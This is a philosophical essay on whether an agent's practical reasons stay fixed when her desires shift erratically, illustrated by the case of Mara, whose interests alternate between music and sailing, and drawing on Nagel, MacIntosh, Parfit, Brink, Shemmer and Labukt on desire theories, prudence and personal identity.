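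He first asks what structure an agent's preferences need to guide her choices. They must rank all the outcomes she might bring about, without going in a circle. When she can't be sure of the outcome, they must also include how much she prefers one thing to another. Suppose that on a music day Mara ranks learning the piano above learning to sail, and learning to sail above learning neither. We can give learning the piano a utility of 1 and learning neither a utility of 0. If she would be equally happy with the certainty of learning to sail and a 30 per cent chance of learning the piano (and otherwise learning neither), sailing has a utility of 0.3. To find an act's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If each course has an 80 per cent chance of teaching her the skill, and otherwise teaches her nothing, the piano course has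 an expected utility of 0.8 and the sailing course 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. On a sailing day the two figures are swapped.

For MacIntosh, having a value means having a reason to do whatever best promotes its object, and this applies to changing one's values as much as to any other act. An agent with no values yet may acquire any. Once she has some, what she may do with them depends on how keeping them would affect her chance of getting what she values:

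- **If keeping her values makes success more likely, she must keep them.** This is the usual case, because people pursue what they value. If Mara swapped her music-day preferences for sailing ones, she would buy the sailing course, and by her music-day standard she would get 0.24 instead of 0.8.
- **If replacing them makes success more likely, she must replace them.** MacIntosh borrows the example of a man who wants to be attractive to women, when men who have that desire look unattractive. He should stop wanting it.
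- **If it makes no difference, she may do either.** Someone who prefers collecting peaches to anything else is free to take up philosophy once peaches are extinct and the ones he collected have rotted.

Many changes of desire involve no conflict. If someone wants on Friday to be in Montreal on Monday, he will want to board a plane on Monday, but he doesn't need to want that on Friday. The later desire exists only to serve the earlier one.

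The hardest case for MacIntosh is one in which an agent's old values require her to adopt opposing ones. He describes a prisoner who cares only about shortening his sentence. Others will help the prisoner only if he stops caring solely about that and comes to prefer keeping agreements to cooperate, so he has a reason to change. Afterwards, he may keep an agreement even though breaking it would have shortened his sentence, and his new value seems to defeat his old one. MacIntosh replies that the two values never bind the prisoner at the same time. He should serve the old value until the change is due, and the new one afterwards. He then owes nothing to the old value, on MacIntosh's view, because it required him to give it up.

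So a rational agent acquires new values only when her old ones require or permit it. Her reasons at any time come only from the values she holds then, not from past or future ones. MacIntosh concludes that the desire theory never requires her to serve two sets of values at once.

### Reasons that require their own revision

MacIntosh also argues that reasons can't be necessarily timeless, even if Nagel is right that they come from the goodness of what an act would bring about. His main example, from Gregory Kavka, is a national leader who wants as little harm as possible. A hostile power will probably launch a nuclear attack unless she forms a genuine desire to retaliate, and it can detect bluffing. Retaliation would be pointless, because everyone it was meant to protect would already be dead, and it would only kill the other half of the world. So the leader's desire to prevent harm gives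 her a reason to acquire a desire to do enormous harm.

MacIntosh thinks that Nagel's theory contradicts itself in this case. According to Nagel, it is rational to bring about good outcomes, so the leader should visit a hypnotist who can give her the desire to retaliate. But Nagel also thinks that acting requires desire, and that the desires it is rational to have are desires for good outcomes. The desire to retaliate is a desire for a terrible outcome, so she should not visit the hypnotist. The theory both requires and forbids the visit, so it can't guide her. MacIntosh's solution is to let the standard change, so that once the leader has the new desire, it determines what is rational for her. He suspects that for any desire we can imagine a situation in which the best way to achieve its object is to give the desire up, which would mean that no reason is guaranteed to last.

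Nagel could reply that a theory of reasons might be true even though it sometimes gives people reason to stop believing it or acting on it. On this view, the leader should visit the hypnotist because that makes an attack less likely. The desire she acquires there is worth having, although it is a desire for something bad, and if the attack came anyway, nothing would count in favour of retaliating. MacIntosh considers this reply but rejects it on the grounds that a requirement to bring about good outcomes carries with it a requirement to desire them, so the contradiction returns. But if people should desire good outcomes only because such desires usually help to bring them about, the requirement to desire them lapses when the desires don't help, and the contradiction disappears. The example shows that the desires a person ought to have may change, but it is less clear whether it shows that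 what counts in favour of her acts may change too.

Even if MacIntosh is right, it doesn't follow that Mara's reasons change. Her situation differs from the leader's because coming to care about sailing doesn't help her learn the piano. MacIntosh accepts that, on the timeless theory, someone who never faced a situation like the leader's should always have the same basic desires, though he thinks this would be a matter of luck.

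### Erratic shifts

Mara's shifts between music and sailing are not rational revisions. Each shift is a change for the worse by the standard she holds beforehand, so MacIntosh's rules would require her to keep her current interest if she could.

MacIntosh discusses one change of this kind, in which growing up will inevitably replace one value with another that conflicts with it. He classifies the change as non-rational rather than irrational, because nobody can be required to do the impossible. The person should serve the old value while holding it and the new one afterwards. For Mara, this means choosing the piano course on music days and the sailing course on sailing days. On a music day, her future interest in sailing is a fact she has to plan around, like the weather, and not a reason for her to do anything.

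It is doubtful that this result follows from his theory. Mara can't be criticised for a shift she could not prevent, but that doesn't show that her new interest gives her reasons. If a blow to the head makes someone believe the bank is shut, nobody can blame her for the belief, but it is still poor evidence about the bank. MacIntosh's general rule is that an agent's values are permissible only if they developed from her earliest ones through changes that did not work against the values she had at the time. In a footnote, he asks whether someone who undergoes a non-rational change should go on serving the last value she held rationally, but he leaves the question open.

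If she should, the desire theory would give Mara fixed reasons after all, but in an implausible way. If her first phase was about music, she would have a reason to choose the piano on every sailing day for the rest of her life, even though nothing about the piano moved her on those days. If sailing had come first, it would be the other way round. Most desire theorists would reject this, because they don't think it matters which interest she had first.

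They can say instead that desires, unlike beliefs, need no support, so Mara's new interest gives her reasons just because she has it. But then MacIntosh's rules about rational change don't show what he meant them to show, that a rational agent's values can't come into troubling conflict. Mara's can, through no failure of reasoning on her part. To defend the desire theory here, he has to deny that it is absurd for her to work on Friday against what she will want on Saturday, which means rejecting premise 4.

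### What a desire theorist can add

Some of the apparent absurdity disappears once we consider how likely Mara's plans are to succeed. MacIntosh describes someone who prefers a demanding career to a moderately demanding one, and either to a series of temporary jobs. She expects that a strong desire for children will later ruin the demanding career. Even if she doesn't care now about having children, she does better by her present values if she trains for the moderate one. Similarly, suppose the piano school also offers a three-week course, and that on a music day Mara gives finishing the long course a utility of 1, finishing the short one 0.6 and finishing neither 0. If she has a 30 per cent chance of finishing the long course and an 80 per cent chance of finishing the short one, the short course has the higher expected utility, 0.48 against 0.3. Her future interest in sailing therefore gives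 her a reason to choose the short course, even if on a music day she doesn't care whether she ever sails again.

Desire theorists can also appeal to a desire that lasts through every phase. If Mara wants her life to go well whatever she cares about at the time, she has a reason on a music day to keep her sailing gear. MacIntosh calls this desire a prudent preference, and most people seem to have one. Nagel would object that her reason then depends on a desire she might have lacked, but the desire theorist can accept this. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* questions why an aspect of our future should influence us now if we truly don't care about it.

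That leaves an agent who has no such concern and whose acts can't be reversed. Suppose Mara doesn't care at all how her later phases go, and on a music day she could trade her boat, which she could never replace, for a slightly better piano. On the desire theory, she has a reason to trade and perhaps none against it. On Nagel's view, she has a strong reason to keep the boat, because she will want to sail again.

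Many people will side with Nagel here, but a desire theorist can still say that Mara is imprudent without being irrational, just as someone who took a stranger's boat to pay for a piano would act wrongly but not necessarily irrationally. Nagel would welcome the comparison, because he thought a person who ignores her own future and a person who ignores other people make the same kind of mistake. But the comparison won't persuade someone who already doubts that everyone has a reason to care about strangers.

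## What past and future interests contribute to present reasons

One can reject Nagel's conclusion that reasons are timeless without holding that only present desires count. On a music day, Mara could still have some reason to provide for her sailing, though perhaps a weaker one than Nagel thought.

### Self-interest and present aims

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares two theories of what people have most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would make her whole life go best for her, and a benefit counts equally whenever it comes. On the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what she wants at the time of acting. Parfit defended a version of the present-aim theory in the book, but he later denied that desires give reasons.

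Parfit distinguishes three versions of the present-aim theory. On the instrumental version, which is close to the simplest desire theory, a desire gives a reason whatever it is for. On the deliberative version, a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. On the critical version, which Parfit prefers, some desires are irrational and give no reasons. Others may be rationally required, in which case a person has reason to fulfil them even if she doesn't have them. Parfit imagines a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

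A supporter of the critical version can also say that everyone must care equally about all parts of her own life, as long as this need not be her strongest concern. Mara would then have some reason on a music day to protect her welfare during her sailing phases, even if she didn't care about it. So both theories can require concern for the future, but they disagree about whether a person's own good must always come first. Parfit thinks it need not, since a composer can rationally care more about writing a masterpiece than about how well her life goes for her. If Mara most wants on a music day to play one sonata superbly, she may have most reason to take the piano course even if her life as a whole would go slightly better with sailing.

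The self-interest theory's implications for Mara depend on what makes a life go well. Parfit pays particular attention to the view that a person's good consists in having her desires fulfilled throughout her life. If this view is right, the theory counts the interests of all Mara's phases equally.

### Favouring one person but no particular time

On the self-interest theory, the fact that an act would benefit Mara gives her a reason to do it but gives a stranger none. The theory is relative to persons in this way, but neutral between times. Parfit argues that this combination is unstable.

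Suppose a moralist asks Mara why she should care more about her own desires than about a stranger's. She can reply that she is asking what she should do, and the stranger's desires are not hers. But a present-aim theorist can give the same kind of reply when asked why Mara should care more about today's desires than about next month's. She is asking what she should do now, and next month's desires are not hers now. If the first reply is good, the second seems good too. If the second is bad because a reason must hold at every time, a similar argument may show that a reason must hold for every person, which would also defeat the self-interest theory. Parfit admits the analogy is only formal, since times are not much like people, but he thinks anyone who treats "I" and "now" differently must explain why.

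Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, uses compensation to explain why it makes sense to require sacrifices within a life without requiring them between lives. If Mara gives up some piano practice so that she can sail next month, she benefits from her own sacrifice. If she gives it up so that a stranger can sail, she gets nothing unless the stranger compensates her.

A present-aim theorist may object that Mara's present self makes the sacrifice and a later self gets the benefit. Brink answers that a momentary self doesn't last long enough to be compensated for anything. Longer stretches of a life overlap in countless ways, so it isn't obvious which of them should count. That answer is less convincing for Mara than for most people, because her shifts divide her life at definite points. Brink also compares the present self to a government, which acts for a whole nation although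 most of the nation takes no part in its decisions. But a government usually has some mandate to represent the nation, and a desire theorist will ask what authorizes Mara's present self to represent her whole life.

### Desires that have gone

If all of a person's desires count equally, her past desires count too. Parfit says that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he would later stop wanting it. He did stop, though he never came to think less of poetry. A self-interest theorist who counts all desires equally must say that Parfit still has a strong reason to write poems, which most people would find hard to believe.

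Past desires are easier to set aside when they were conditional on the person continuing to have them. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a diner who wants dessert but will no longer want it after the huge meal he is ordering. If he wants dessert only on condition that he still wants it when it arrives, his desire doesn't conflict with his later one. But many desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and then losing interest because of some new passion. He had wanted Venice to survive whether or not he went on caring about it.

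A self-interest theorist could ignore past desires, but she would then be admitting that it can matter when a person has a desire, and she would need a new explanation of why future desires count as much as present ones. Bricker keeps past desires and combines the preferences a person has at every time into a single ranking for the whole life. His example is an old man who achieved everything he wanted in his youth and now thinks those goals were worthless. The man lived prudently by his youthful standards but wasted his life by his present ones, and Bricker thinks a theory of prudence must account for both. He adds that the man would have been more prudent if he had also become someone who could accept his earlier goals. Bricker is only describing what prudence is, and he leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent.

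Mara differs from Parfit's former poet because her lost interests come back. On a sailing day she has no wish to play the piano, but she had one last week and will probably have it again. Someone who gives no weight to past desires can therefore still think she has a reason to keep her scores. If her interest in music had gone for good, she would have that reason only if past desires count or if something other than her desires supplied it. So it is easier to argue that an agent's reasons stay fixed when her lost interests return than when they are gone permanently.

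### The Russian nobleman

People sometimes lose a desire because they change their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit discusses Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. On the self-interest theory, he should give those later values as much weight as his present ones, even if he now thinks they are worthless. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational, and perhaps impossible, because nobody can give equal weight to values they believe are justified and values they believe are contemptible.

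The young man might wonder why he should trust his present judgement more than his later one. If he expects to grow wiser, and knows what he will come to think, he has in effect changed his mind already. If he expects his judgement to decline, he should stay with his present values. If he doubts that he is more likely to be right now than later, he should also doubt that he is more likely to be right than other sensible people, and this would lead him to give weight to their values too. None of these thoughts supports giving equal weight to all of his own values and none to anyone else's.

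Parfit's best-known case of this kind is about a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Parfit uses the case mainly to ask whether her promise would still bind her, which depends partly on personal identity.

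The theories of reasons also differ on this case. On the present-aim theory, the young man should sign, because the document best serves the ideals he has now. If his ideals fade, then on the same theory he will have a reason in middle age to ask his wife to revoke it. On the critical version of the theory, both conclusions assume that neither set of ideals is irrational.

On the self-interest theory, a man who wants to give away his land but will later want to keep it has to consider both desires. If fulfilling the first would make his life go better, so would fulfilling the second, which he may have for much longer. So he should probably keep at least some of the land, even though he despises the future self who will want it. Nagel's view that reasons are timeless seems to have a similar result, but Brink points out that Nagel was unsure whether it applies when someone finds his future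 values pernicious.

On the view that reasons come from what is worth doing, if the peasants ought to have the land, the nobleman has the same reason to give it to them before and after his ideals fade.

### Prudence and authenticity

The nobleman seems to face a choice between prudence and authenticity. Prudence requires him to make allowances for the person he will become, while authenticity seems to require him to act on the ideals he sincerely holds. Brink, who discusses this conflict in *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) and again in 2010, argues that it is only apparent. Authenticity means being true to oneself, and a person is more than her present self, so she is true to herself only if she takes account of all the reasonable ideals she will hold in her life.

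Brink first suggests that many of these conflicts are avoidable. A young socialist is unlikely to become a complacent landowner whatever he does in the meantime, and if his ideals are worthwhile he can often act in ways that help him keep them. When a conflict can't be avoided, what he has reason to do depends on how good the ideals are:

- **The later ideal is better.** The agent has no reason to act on her present ideal, even if she is in no position to see this. By the same reasoning, if her present ideal is better, she need not make allowances for a worse one she will hold later.
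- **Both ideals are worthless.** She should look for a third that has some merit.
- **Both are valuable, and about equally so.** She should try to leave room for both. Brink's example is a young athlete whose career could damage her health and leave her without the training for a later profession. If there is no way to do reasonably well at both, she may settle for limited success in each, or choose between them in a way that gives each an equal chance, such as tossing a coin.

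So the nobleman should sign the document if socialism is the better ideal, and should not sign it if his later views are better. If both have merit, he might give away part of the land.

Brink's neutrality is more plausible than the kind Parfit attacked, because it doesn't require anyone to give weight to worthless ideals. But it depends on some ideals being better than others, whatever the agent thinks of them. A desire theorist may not accept this, and would then have to treat every change of ideals as a conflict between ideals of equal merit. One could also object that authenticity is about what a person stands for when she acts. If the nobleman keeps a few farms for a later self he despises, it would be odd to praise him for being true to himself.

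Mara's shifts are neither improvements nor corruptions. She doesn't come to believe that sailing is better than music, so Parfit's argument about ideals doesn't apply to her, and on Brink's view her two interests are probably about equally valuable. She can't prevent a conflict by keeping her interest in music alive, since her interests shift whatever she does. But she could leave room for both by buying single lessons in each instead of a long course in either. Bruckner, in *Prudence and justice*, suggests another way to reach a compromise, which is to base principles of prudence on a hypothetical agreement, much as some philosophers base principles of justice on what representatives of different people would accept. If Mara's music and sailing phases each had a representative, the representatives would probably reject a rule that allowed her to spend everything on whichever interest she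 had first.

### Shemmer's Future Looking Subjectivism

Sobel thinks a desire theorist can accept that future desires give someone reasons now. He adopts a principle much like Nagel's, on which a reason someone will have later also gives her a reason now. Like Nagel, he compares it to the principle of taking the means to one's ends.

In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, Yonatan Shemmer objects that Sobel assumes what he needs to prove. The fact that a future concern will be Mara's doesn't show that it should count now. Her birthday ten years from now will also be hers, but she has no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also points out that people give very different weights to their future reasons, and that we don't regard most of these people as irrational.

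But he thinks consulting only present desires is also a mistake. Many people believe they should look after their future health even when they have stronger desires to ignore it. Other desire theorists can explain some of this by appealing to policies. Someone who has decided to drink no more than two glasses of wine may do well to follow her rule without rethinking it in a noisy bar. But if the conversation turns to drinking policies and she has time to think carefully about her own, she can no longer rely on the rule and has to decide again based on what she wants now.

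On Shemmer's view, which he calls Future Looking Subjectivism, all reasons rest on present desires, but a person can sometimes be justified in treating her future reasons as present ones. She does this by adopting a policy with what he calls constitutional protection. A constitution that takes a two-thirds majority to change has some force even while legislators are debating whether to change it. Similarly, desires that conflict with a protected policy count for less, even when the person has plenty of time to reconsider it.

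Such a policy is justified to the extent that a person tends to misjudge how much the future matters to her on a particular subject. Shemmer supports this by arguing that people often misread their own concerns. Temptation, fear or social pressure can make a passing desire seem like something they care about deeply. Thinking for longer may not help, because they start with the wrong idea of what they care about. In his example, Ilya, a 20-year-old planning a road trip, knows that his friends may persuade him to speed, so he decides in advance to treat the agony he might suffer in an accident as an important reason. If he is right about how his friends affect him, this makes him more likely to act on what he really cares about.

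Future reasons therefore matter now to someone like Ilya, but not to someone who doesn't care about the future and knows it. If the nobleman's radical friends have led him to overlook how much he already cares about his later security, he should give some weight to the reasons he will have for keeping the land. If he is right that he cares only about the peasants, he should sign the document.

Whether the policy turns future reasons into present ones is debatable. Shemmer accepts that it may occasionally lead someone to act against the reasons she actually has, although following it would still be rational. In that case the future reason seems to work more like a safety rule. Acting as if it applied is a good idea, but the reason may not count in favour of the act.

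### Foreseen and unforeseen phases

Suppose that on a music day Mara can book one of two week-long classes for next month, one in piano and one in sailing. She will in fact be in a sailing phase that week. In one version, a doctor can forecast her next phase and tells her this. In the other, nobody can forecast it, and as far as she knows the two interests are equally likely.

If her wish to take the piano class is conditional on her still caring about music by then, the self-interest theory favours the sailing class in both versions, and Sobel's principle gives her a reason to book it in both. From the doctor's forecast, she only learns of a reason she already has. Without the forecast, she might reasonably pay a little extra for a booking she can change. Brink agrees that uncertainty affects only what it is rational to do given one's beliefs. In his view, the facts favour the sailing class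 because she will get more out of it that week and can make room for music at other times. Bricker also judges prudence by how a person's life actually turns out, whether or not she could have known.

Suppose she wants to be a better pianist next month whatever she cares about by then. On the self-interest theory, she has to weigh this desire against a conflicting future one. The instrumental present-aim theory counts only the present desire, so she has a reason to book the piano class in both versions, provided she would still learn something from it. If she wants to improve only on the condition that she still cares about piano, she has no reason to book the class, though she can't know this without the forecast. She has a reason to book the sailing class only if she now wants to satisfy whatever interest she will have. On a critical version of the present-aim theory that requires concern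 for her whole life, she has some reason to book it even without that desire.

Unpredictability matters more on Shemmer's view, because the policies he describes protect reasons that a person can anticipate. With the forecast, Mara could adopt a policy of giving next month's interest in sailing extra weight when she books. Without it, she doesn't know which interest to protect, so she can adopt only a general policy, such as never paying for a booking she can't change.

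In both versions, she also has to meet his condition about misjudging her concerns. Her later interest in sailing doesn't show that she is wrong to say she doesn't care about it now, because a shift changes her interests and doesn't reveal hidden ones. Better evidence would have to come from a music phase. If she thought on a music day that she had lost her boat, and was relieved to find it was still there, she might care more about her sailing phases than she realises.

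All this assumes there is already a fact about what Mara will care about next month. If her shifts are truly random, there may be no such fact yet, and even an adviser who knew everything about the present could only tell her the odds. The adviser would probably recommend the booking she can change. That advice would concern what she has most reason to do, not just how to cope with her ignorance. If she then entered a sailing phase, a self-interest theorist could say in hindsight that the sailing class would have been better for her, but nothing on the day she booked would have favoured it over the piano class.

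## Personal identity as an argument for and against fixed reasons

Mara is the same person in every phase, which might seem to show that her reasons stay the same. Nagel relied on a related thought when he argued that a prudent person sees herself as one person extended through time. But philosophers have also used theories of personal identity to argue that a great change in someone's psychology weakens her reasons to provide for her own future.

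### One person, one set of reasons?

The simplest argument for fixed reasons has two premises:

1. Reasons belong to persons.
2. Mara is the same person in every phase.
3. So Mara has the same reasons in every phase.

Almost every theory of personal identity supports premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes a biological view, on which a person continues to exist as long as her living organism does, and a psychological view that descends from John Locke. Locke thought someone is the same person as whoever had the experiences she remembers. Thomas Reid objected with the story of an officer who captures an enemy flag and remembers stealing apples as a boy. He later becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten stealing the apples. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the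 general is not the boy, which is impossible.

Modern defenders of the psychological view avoid this result by requiring only a chain of overlapping links. The direct links, which Parfit calls psychological connectedness, include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and continuing to have a belief or desire. A person is strongly connected to herself a day earlier if she has at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Mara's memory, beliefs and abilities survive every shift, so she should pass this test easily.

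But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a thing can change its properties and remain the same thing. Debts also belong to people, and Mara's debt ends when she pays it, even though she is still Mara. Similarly, she could have a reason on Friday and lose it on Saturday without becoming someone else.

We could make the argument valid by adding that a person's reasons depend only on features she keeps for as long as she exists. That premise is too strong, since Mara's reason to eat lunch depends on whether she has already eaten. We could instead add Nagel's claim that reasons are timeless. The conclusion then follows, but it depends mostly on timelessness, which Nagel's opponents already reject.

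A third premise would rely more on identity. Every part of Mara's life is equally part of her life, so perhaps she must be equally concerned about every part. If so, she has as much reason on a music day as on a sailing day to provide for her sailing phases. Parfit considers a similar argument for the self-interest theory, and replies that all parts of a life are equally part of it only in a trivial sense. A man's children and distant cousins are equally his relatives if "relative" just means someone who shares an ancestor with him, and in that sense birds are his relatives too. But his cousins could not use this to claim the same inheritance as his children.

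Parfit accepts that the argument would be good if identity were a deep fact beyond all physical and psychological links, such as the persistence of a soul. Someone who believes in souls can therefore use it. Locke, Butler and Reid all thought that identity grounds a person's concern for her own future, though they disagreed about what identity is. But identity could be necessary for this concern without requiring her to care equally about all parts of her future.

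### What matters in survival

Parfit thinks a person's existence over time consists in physical and psychological connections, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. On this view, which philosophers call reductionism, there is no deep fact about personal identity beyond those connections.

Parfit also argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose he divides into two people, each psychologically continuous with him. He can't be both, because they are two people and he is one, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. So he is neither. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity. Since connectedness comes in degrees, he thinks someone can rationally care less about a part of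 her future to which she is less connected.

We can turn this into an argument that Mara's reasons change:

1. Mara's reasons for special concern about a later phase rest on her psychological connectedness and continuity with it.
2. An erratic shift abruptly reduces connectedness.
3. When a ground for concern is present to a lesser degree, the reason it gives is weaker.
4. So on a music day Mara has less reason to provide for a sailing phase than for another music phase.

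Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Parfit once defended his conclusion with the general principle that it isn't irrational to think an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. He later accepted the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that this begs the question, because an opponent can say that connectedness within an ordinary life is an exception. Parfit compares his mistake to drawing a black marble from a jar and insisting that it must be white because all the others were. He still thinks the principle holds for many relations, such as friendship and complicity, and that denying it for connectedness is indefensible.

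A critic could reply that some relations matter only up to a threshold. A woman of fifty is further past the voting age than a woman of twenty, but she has no greater right to vote. If connectedness works like this, and all of Mara's phases are above the threshold, she has as much reason to care about her sailing phases as about her music phases.

Even if premise 3 is true of some relations, Parfit's own conclusion is weaker than step 4. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) emphasises that Parfit thinks reduced connectedness permits a person to care less but doesn't require it. On this reading, Mara can rationally give her sailing phases either less weight or full weight. Some philosophers attribute to Parfit the stronger view that the strength of a person's self-interested reasons is proportional to her connectedness. Only the stronger view implies that Mara's reasons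 themselves weaken.

Some philosophers go further and say that if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason for special concern about her own future. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim and thinks that both it and its denial are defensible. In John Perry's version, a person has the same reason to prevent her own future pain as to prevent a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with her present projects. *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* also uses cases in which identity seems to break down, and concludes that people can't rationally give special weight to their own self-interest. If that is right, Mara's shifts make no difference to her self-interested reasons, because those reasons never had special weight.

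Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If the boy is only weakly connected to the man who will suffer, we may be unable to call him irrational. But Parfit thinks we can call what he does morally wrong, because people should treat their future selves no worse than morality allows them to treat anyone else. Similarly, even if Mara has little self-interested reason to keep an irreplaceable boat rather than trade it for a slightly better piano, she may have a moral reason to keep it, and that reason need not weaken when her interests shift.

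If Mara's phases are in some ways like different people, they might also make separate agreements with others. Suppose on a music day she gives a friend the money for the piano course and makes him promise to spend it on the course, whatever she says later. On the next sailing day, she asks for it back. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to her. A smoker who begs for cigarettes may not count as being of sound mind, because addiction clouds his judgement, but Mara's judgement is clear. So the friend can refuse only if he thinks he made the promise to a different self.

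The Russian nobleman's wife can say something like this more plausibly, because her husband told her that he would cease to exist if he lost his ideals. Mara would hardly say the same about her interest in the piano. That interest will also probably return, and the friend can then ask her whether she still wants him to keep his promise.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are only illustrative. Suppose that connectedness is measured from 0 to 1, that desires make up half of it, and that all the other links between Mara's phases are intact. If two phases share a proportion *s* of her desires, then:

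connectedness = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *s*

A music phase and a sailing phase share 30 per cent of her desires, including those about her friends, food and sleep, so their connectedness is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Two music phases share 95 per cent, so theirs is 0.5 + 0.475 = 0.975.

Suppose also that her reasons are proportional to connectedness, and that each course would bring her 10 units of benefit, all of it in phases when she has the matching interest. On a music day, the piano course counts for 9.75 and the sailing course for 6.5. On a sailing day, the figures are reversed, so she still has a reason to take the piano course, but the sailing course outweighs it. On the simplest desire theory, she would have no reason to take the piano course that day, while on a temporally neutral theory her reason would be just as strong as before.

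More strangely, the same figures imply that Mara, on a music day, should care less about pain in a coming sailing phase than about pain in the music phase after it. Suppose she knows that she will be in a sailing phase next week and a music phase the week after, and she must have either ten hours of toothache next week or seven hours the week after. The ten hours count for 10 × 0.65 = 6.5, and the seven hours count for 7 × 0.975 = 6.825, so she should choose the ten hours.

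This looks a little like the case of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Someone who accepts the result could answer that shared desires, unlike the day of the week, affect how a person is related to her future. But an hour of toothache hurts just as much whether Mara cares about music or sailing. Shared desires more plausibly affect how much reason she has to support a later phase's projects than how much reason she has to spare that phase pain. Proportional concern treats the two in the same way, which is a good reason to doubt it.

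A defender of proportional concern could make the skip smaller by counting continuity as well as connectedness, since Parfit thinks both matter. All of Mara's phases are fully continuous with one another. If the two relations have equal weight, the sailing phase counts for 0.825 and the later music phase for 0.9875. Mara should then choose the seven hours, though she would still choose ten over nine.

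The skip also depends on whether a desire that returns connects the two phases that have it. One of Parfit's examples of a connection is a desire that continues, but Mara's desire to play the piano doesn't obviously continue through the sailing phase. If only uninterrupted desires count, two music phases with a sailing phase between them share at most the 30 per cent of desires that lasted throughout. Their connectedness is then at most 0.65, so the later music phase has no advantage over the sailing phase.

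Parfit might still count the returning desire as a psychological connection, because he thinks such a connection can have any cause. The desire would qualify if Mara wants to play in two weeks partly because she wants to play now, for instance because her brain has stored the interest in the meantime. If each music phase instead arose independently, the later desire would only resemble the earlier one. The case as described is compatible with both possibilities.

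The decision to give desires half the weight is also arbitrary, and changing it makes a large difference:

| Weight of desires | Music phase and sailing phase | Two music phases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| 50 per cent | 0.65 | 0.975 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 | 0.955 |

Parfit doesn't give a weight. He defines strong connectedness by the number of links, and it isn't clear how to count them. Mara's interest in music could be one desire or two hundred, depending on whether her wish to learn each piece counts separately. *A Transformationist Account of Personal Continuity* (2014), a dissertation chapter, tries to develop his account by examining how much the different components of connectedness matter.

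Mara could set the weights herself. Parfit thinks it is too crude to say that half the usual connectedness is half as good as ordinary survival, because it also matters what a person thinks of the features she will gain or lose. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, he would be less connected to his later self but glad of the change. But he would regret it if his desires changed constantly, because he wants his life to have some unity.

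However, if Mara's own view determines the weights, they may change with her interests. On a music day, she might think that losing her interest in music is a serious loss, and on a sailing day that it hardly matters. The standard meant to settle how much reason she has to serve each phase would then depend on the phase she is in.

### Reasons that fade and agents that don't last

In *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, Labukt (2025) argues that people's self-interested reasons fade within months because the body replaces its matter, not because their desires change.

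Labukt imagines that a demon will scan your body tomorrow without harming you and build an exact copy of you on Mars. The demon will make one of you as happy as possible and the other as unhappy as possible, and you may choose which of you gets which life. If you had the same self-interested reason to care about the replica as about yourself, you should be willing to decide by tossing a coin. Labukt thinks you clearly have a reason to choose the happy life for yourself. He concludes that replacing all of someone's matter at once undermines her self-interested reasons.

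Labukt then argues that it makes no difference if the replacement happens one molecule at a time within a tenth of a second, and little difference if a small fraction of the original molecules remains. He argues that the speed doesn't matter either, so ordinary metabolism has the same effect. Studies of mice and rats have found that half of the protein in the brain is replaced in about ten days, and one study of people suggests about twenty. Other molecules last longer, but Labukt estimates that only a small fraction of the relevant ones remain after a year.

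If Labukt is right, Mara has much less self-interested reason to care about next year than about next week. Suppose, for example, that half of the relevant molecules are replaced every two months and that her reasons weaken in proportion. After six months, an eighth of the molecules remain, so her reason to prevent a toothache six months from now is an eighth as strong as her reason to prevent one today. But the same would be true if she had never lost interest in music, so Labukt's argument does not support the claim that erratic shifts change her reasons. It does count against the claim that her reasons stay fixed, because her self-interested reason to secure a particular benefit would get stronger as the date approached.

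Parfit would reject the first step, because he thinks a replica preserves everything that matters. Jeff McMahan rejects the last, because he thinks replacement is less damaging when it is slower. Labukt replies by imagining an infection that speeds up a person's metabolism. In one version, the body replaces half of the relevant molecules every ten days for twenty days, and in the other, every two days for four days. Both replace three-quarters of the molecules, and he sees no reason to hope for the slower one. He admits his conclusion is hard to believe and asks only that we take it seriously.

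One could also deny that Mara's reasons last by denying that they belong to a person who lasts. *Prudence and Perdurance* doubts that a whole life can have reasons. It assigns them to agent-stages, which are short-lived clusters of parts that last long enough to deliberate, rather than to instantaneous parts of a person, since deliberating and acting take time. If this view is right, premise 1 of the original argument is false, or at least misleading.

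But even if Mara consists of agent-stages, it doesn't follow that her reasons change when her interests do. A pianist who never lost interest in music would also consist of many agent-stages, and each of them could have the same kind of reason to practise. Whether Mara's Friday and Saturday stages have the same reasons depends on what reasons are based on. If they are based on what is worth doing, both stages could have equally good reasons to learn the piano, whereas if they are based on present desires, only the Friday stage has such reasons.

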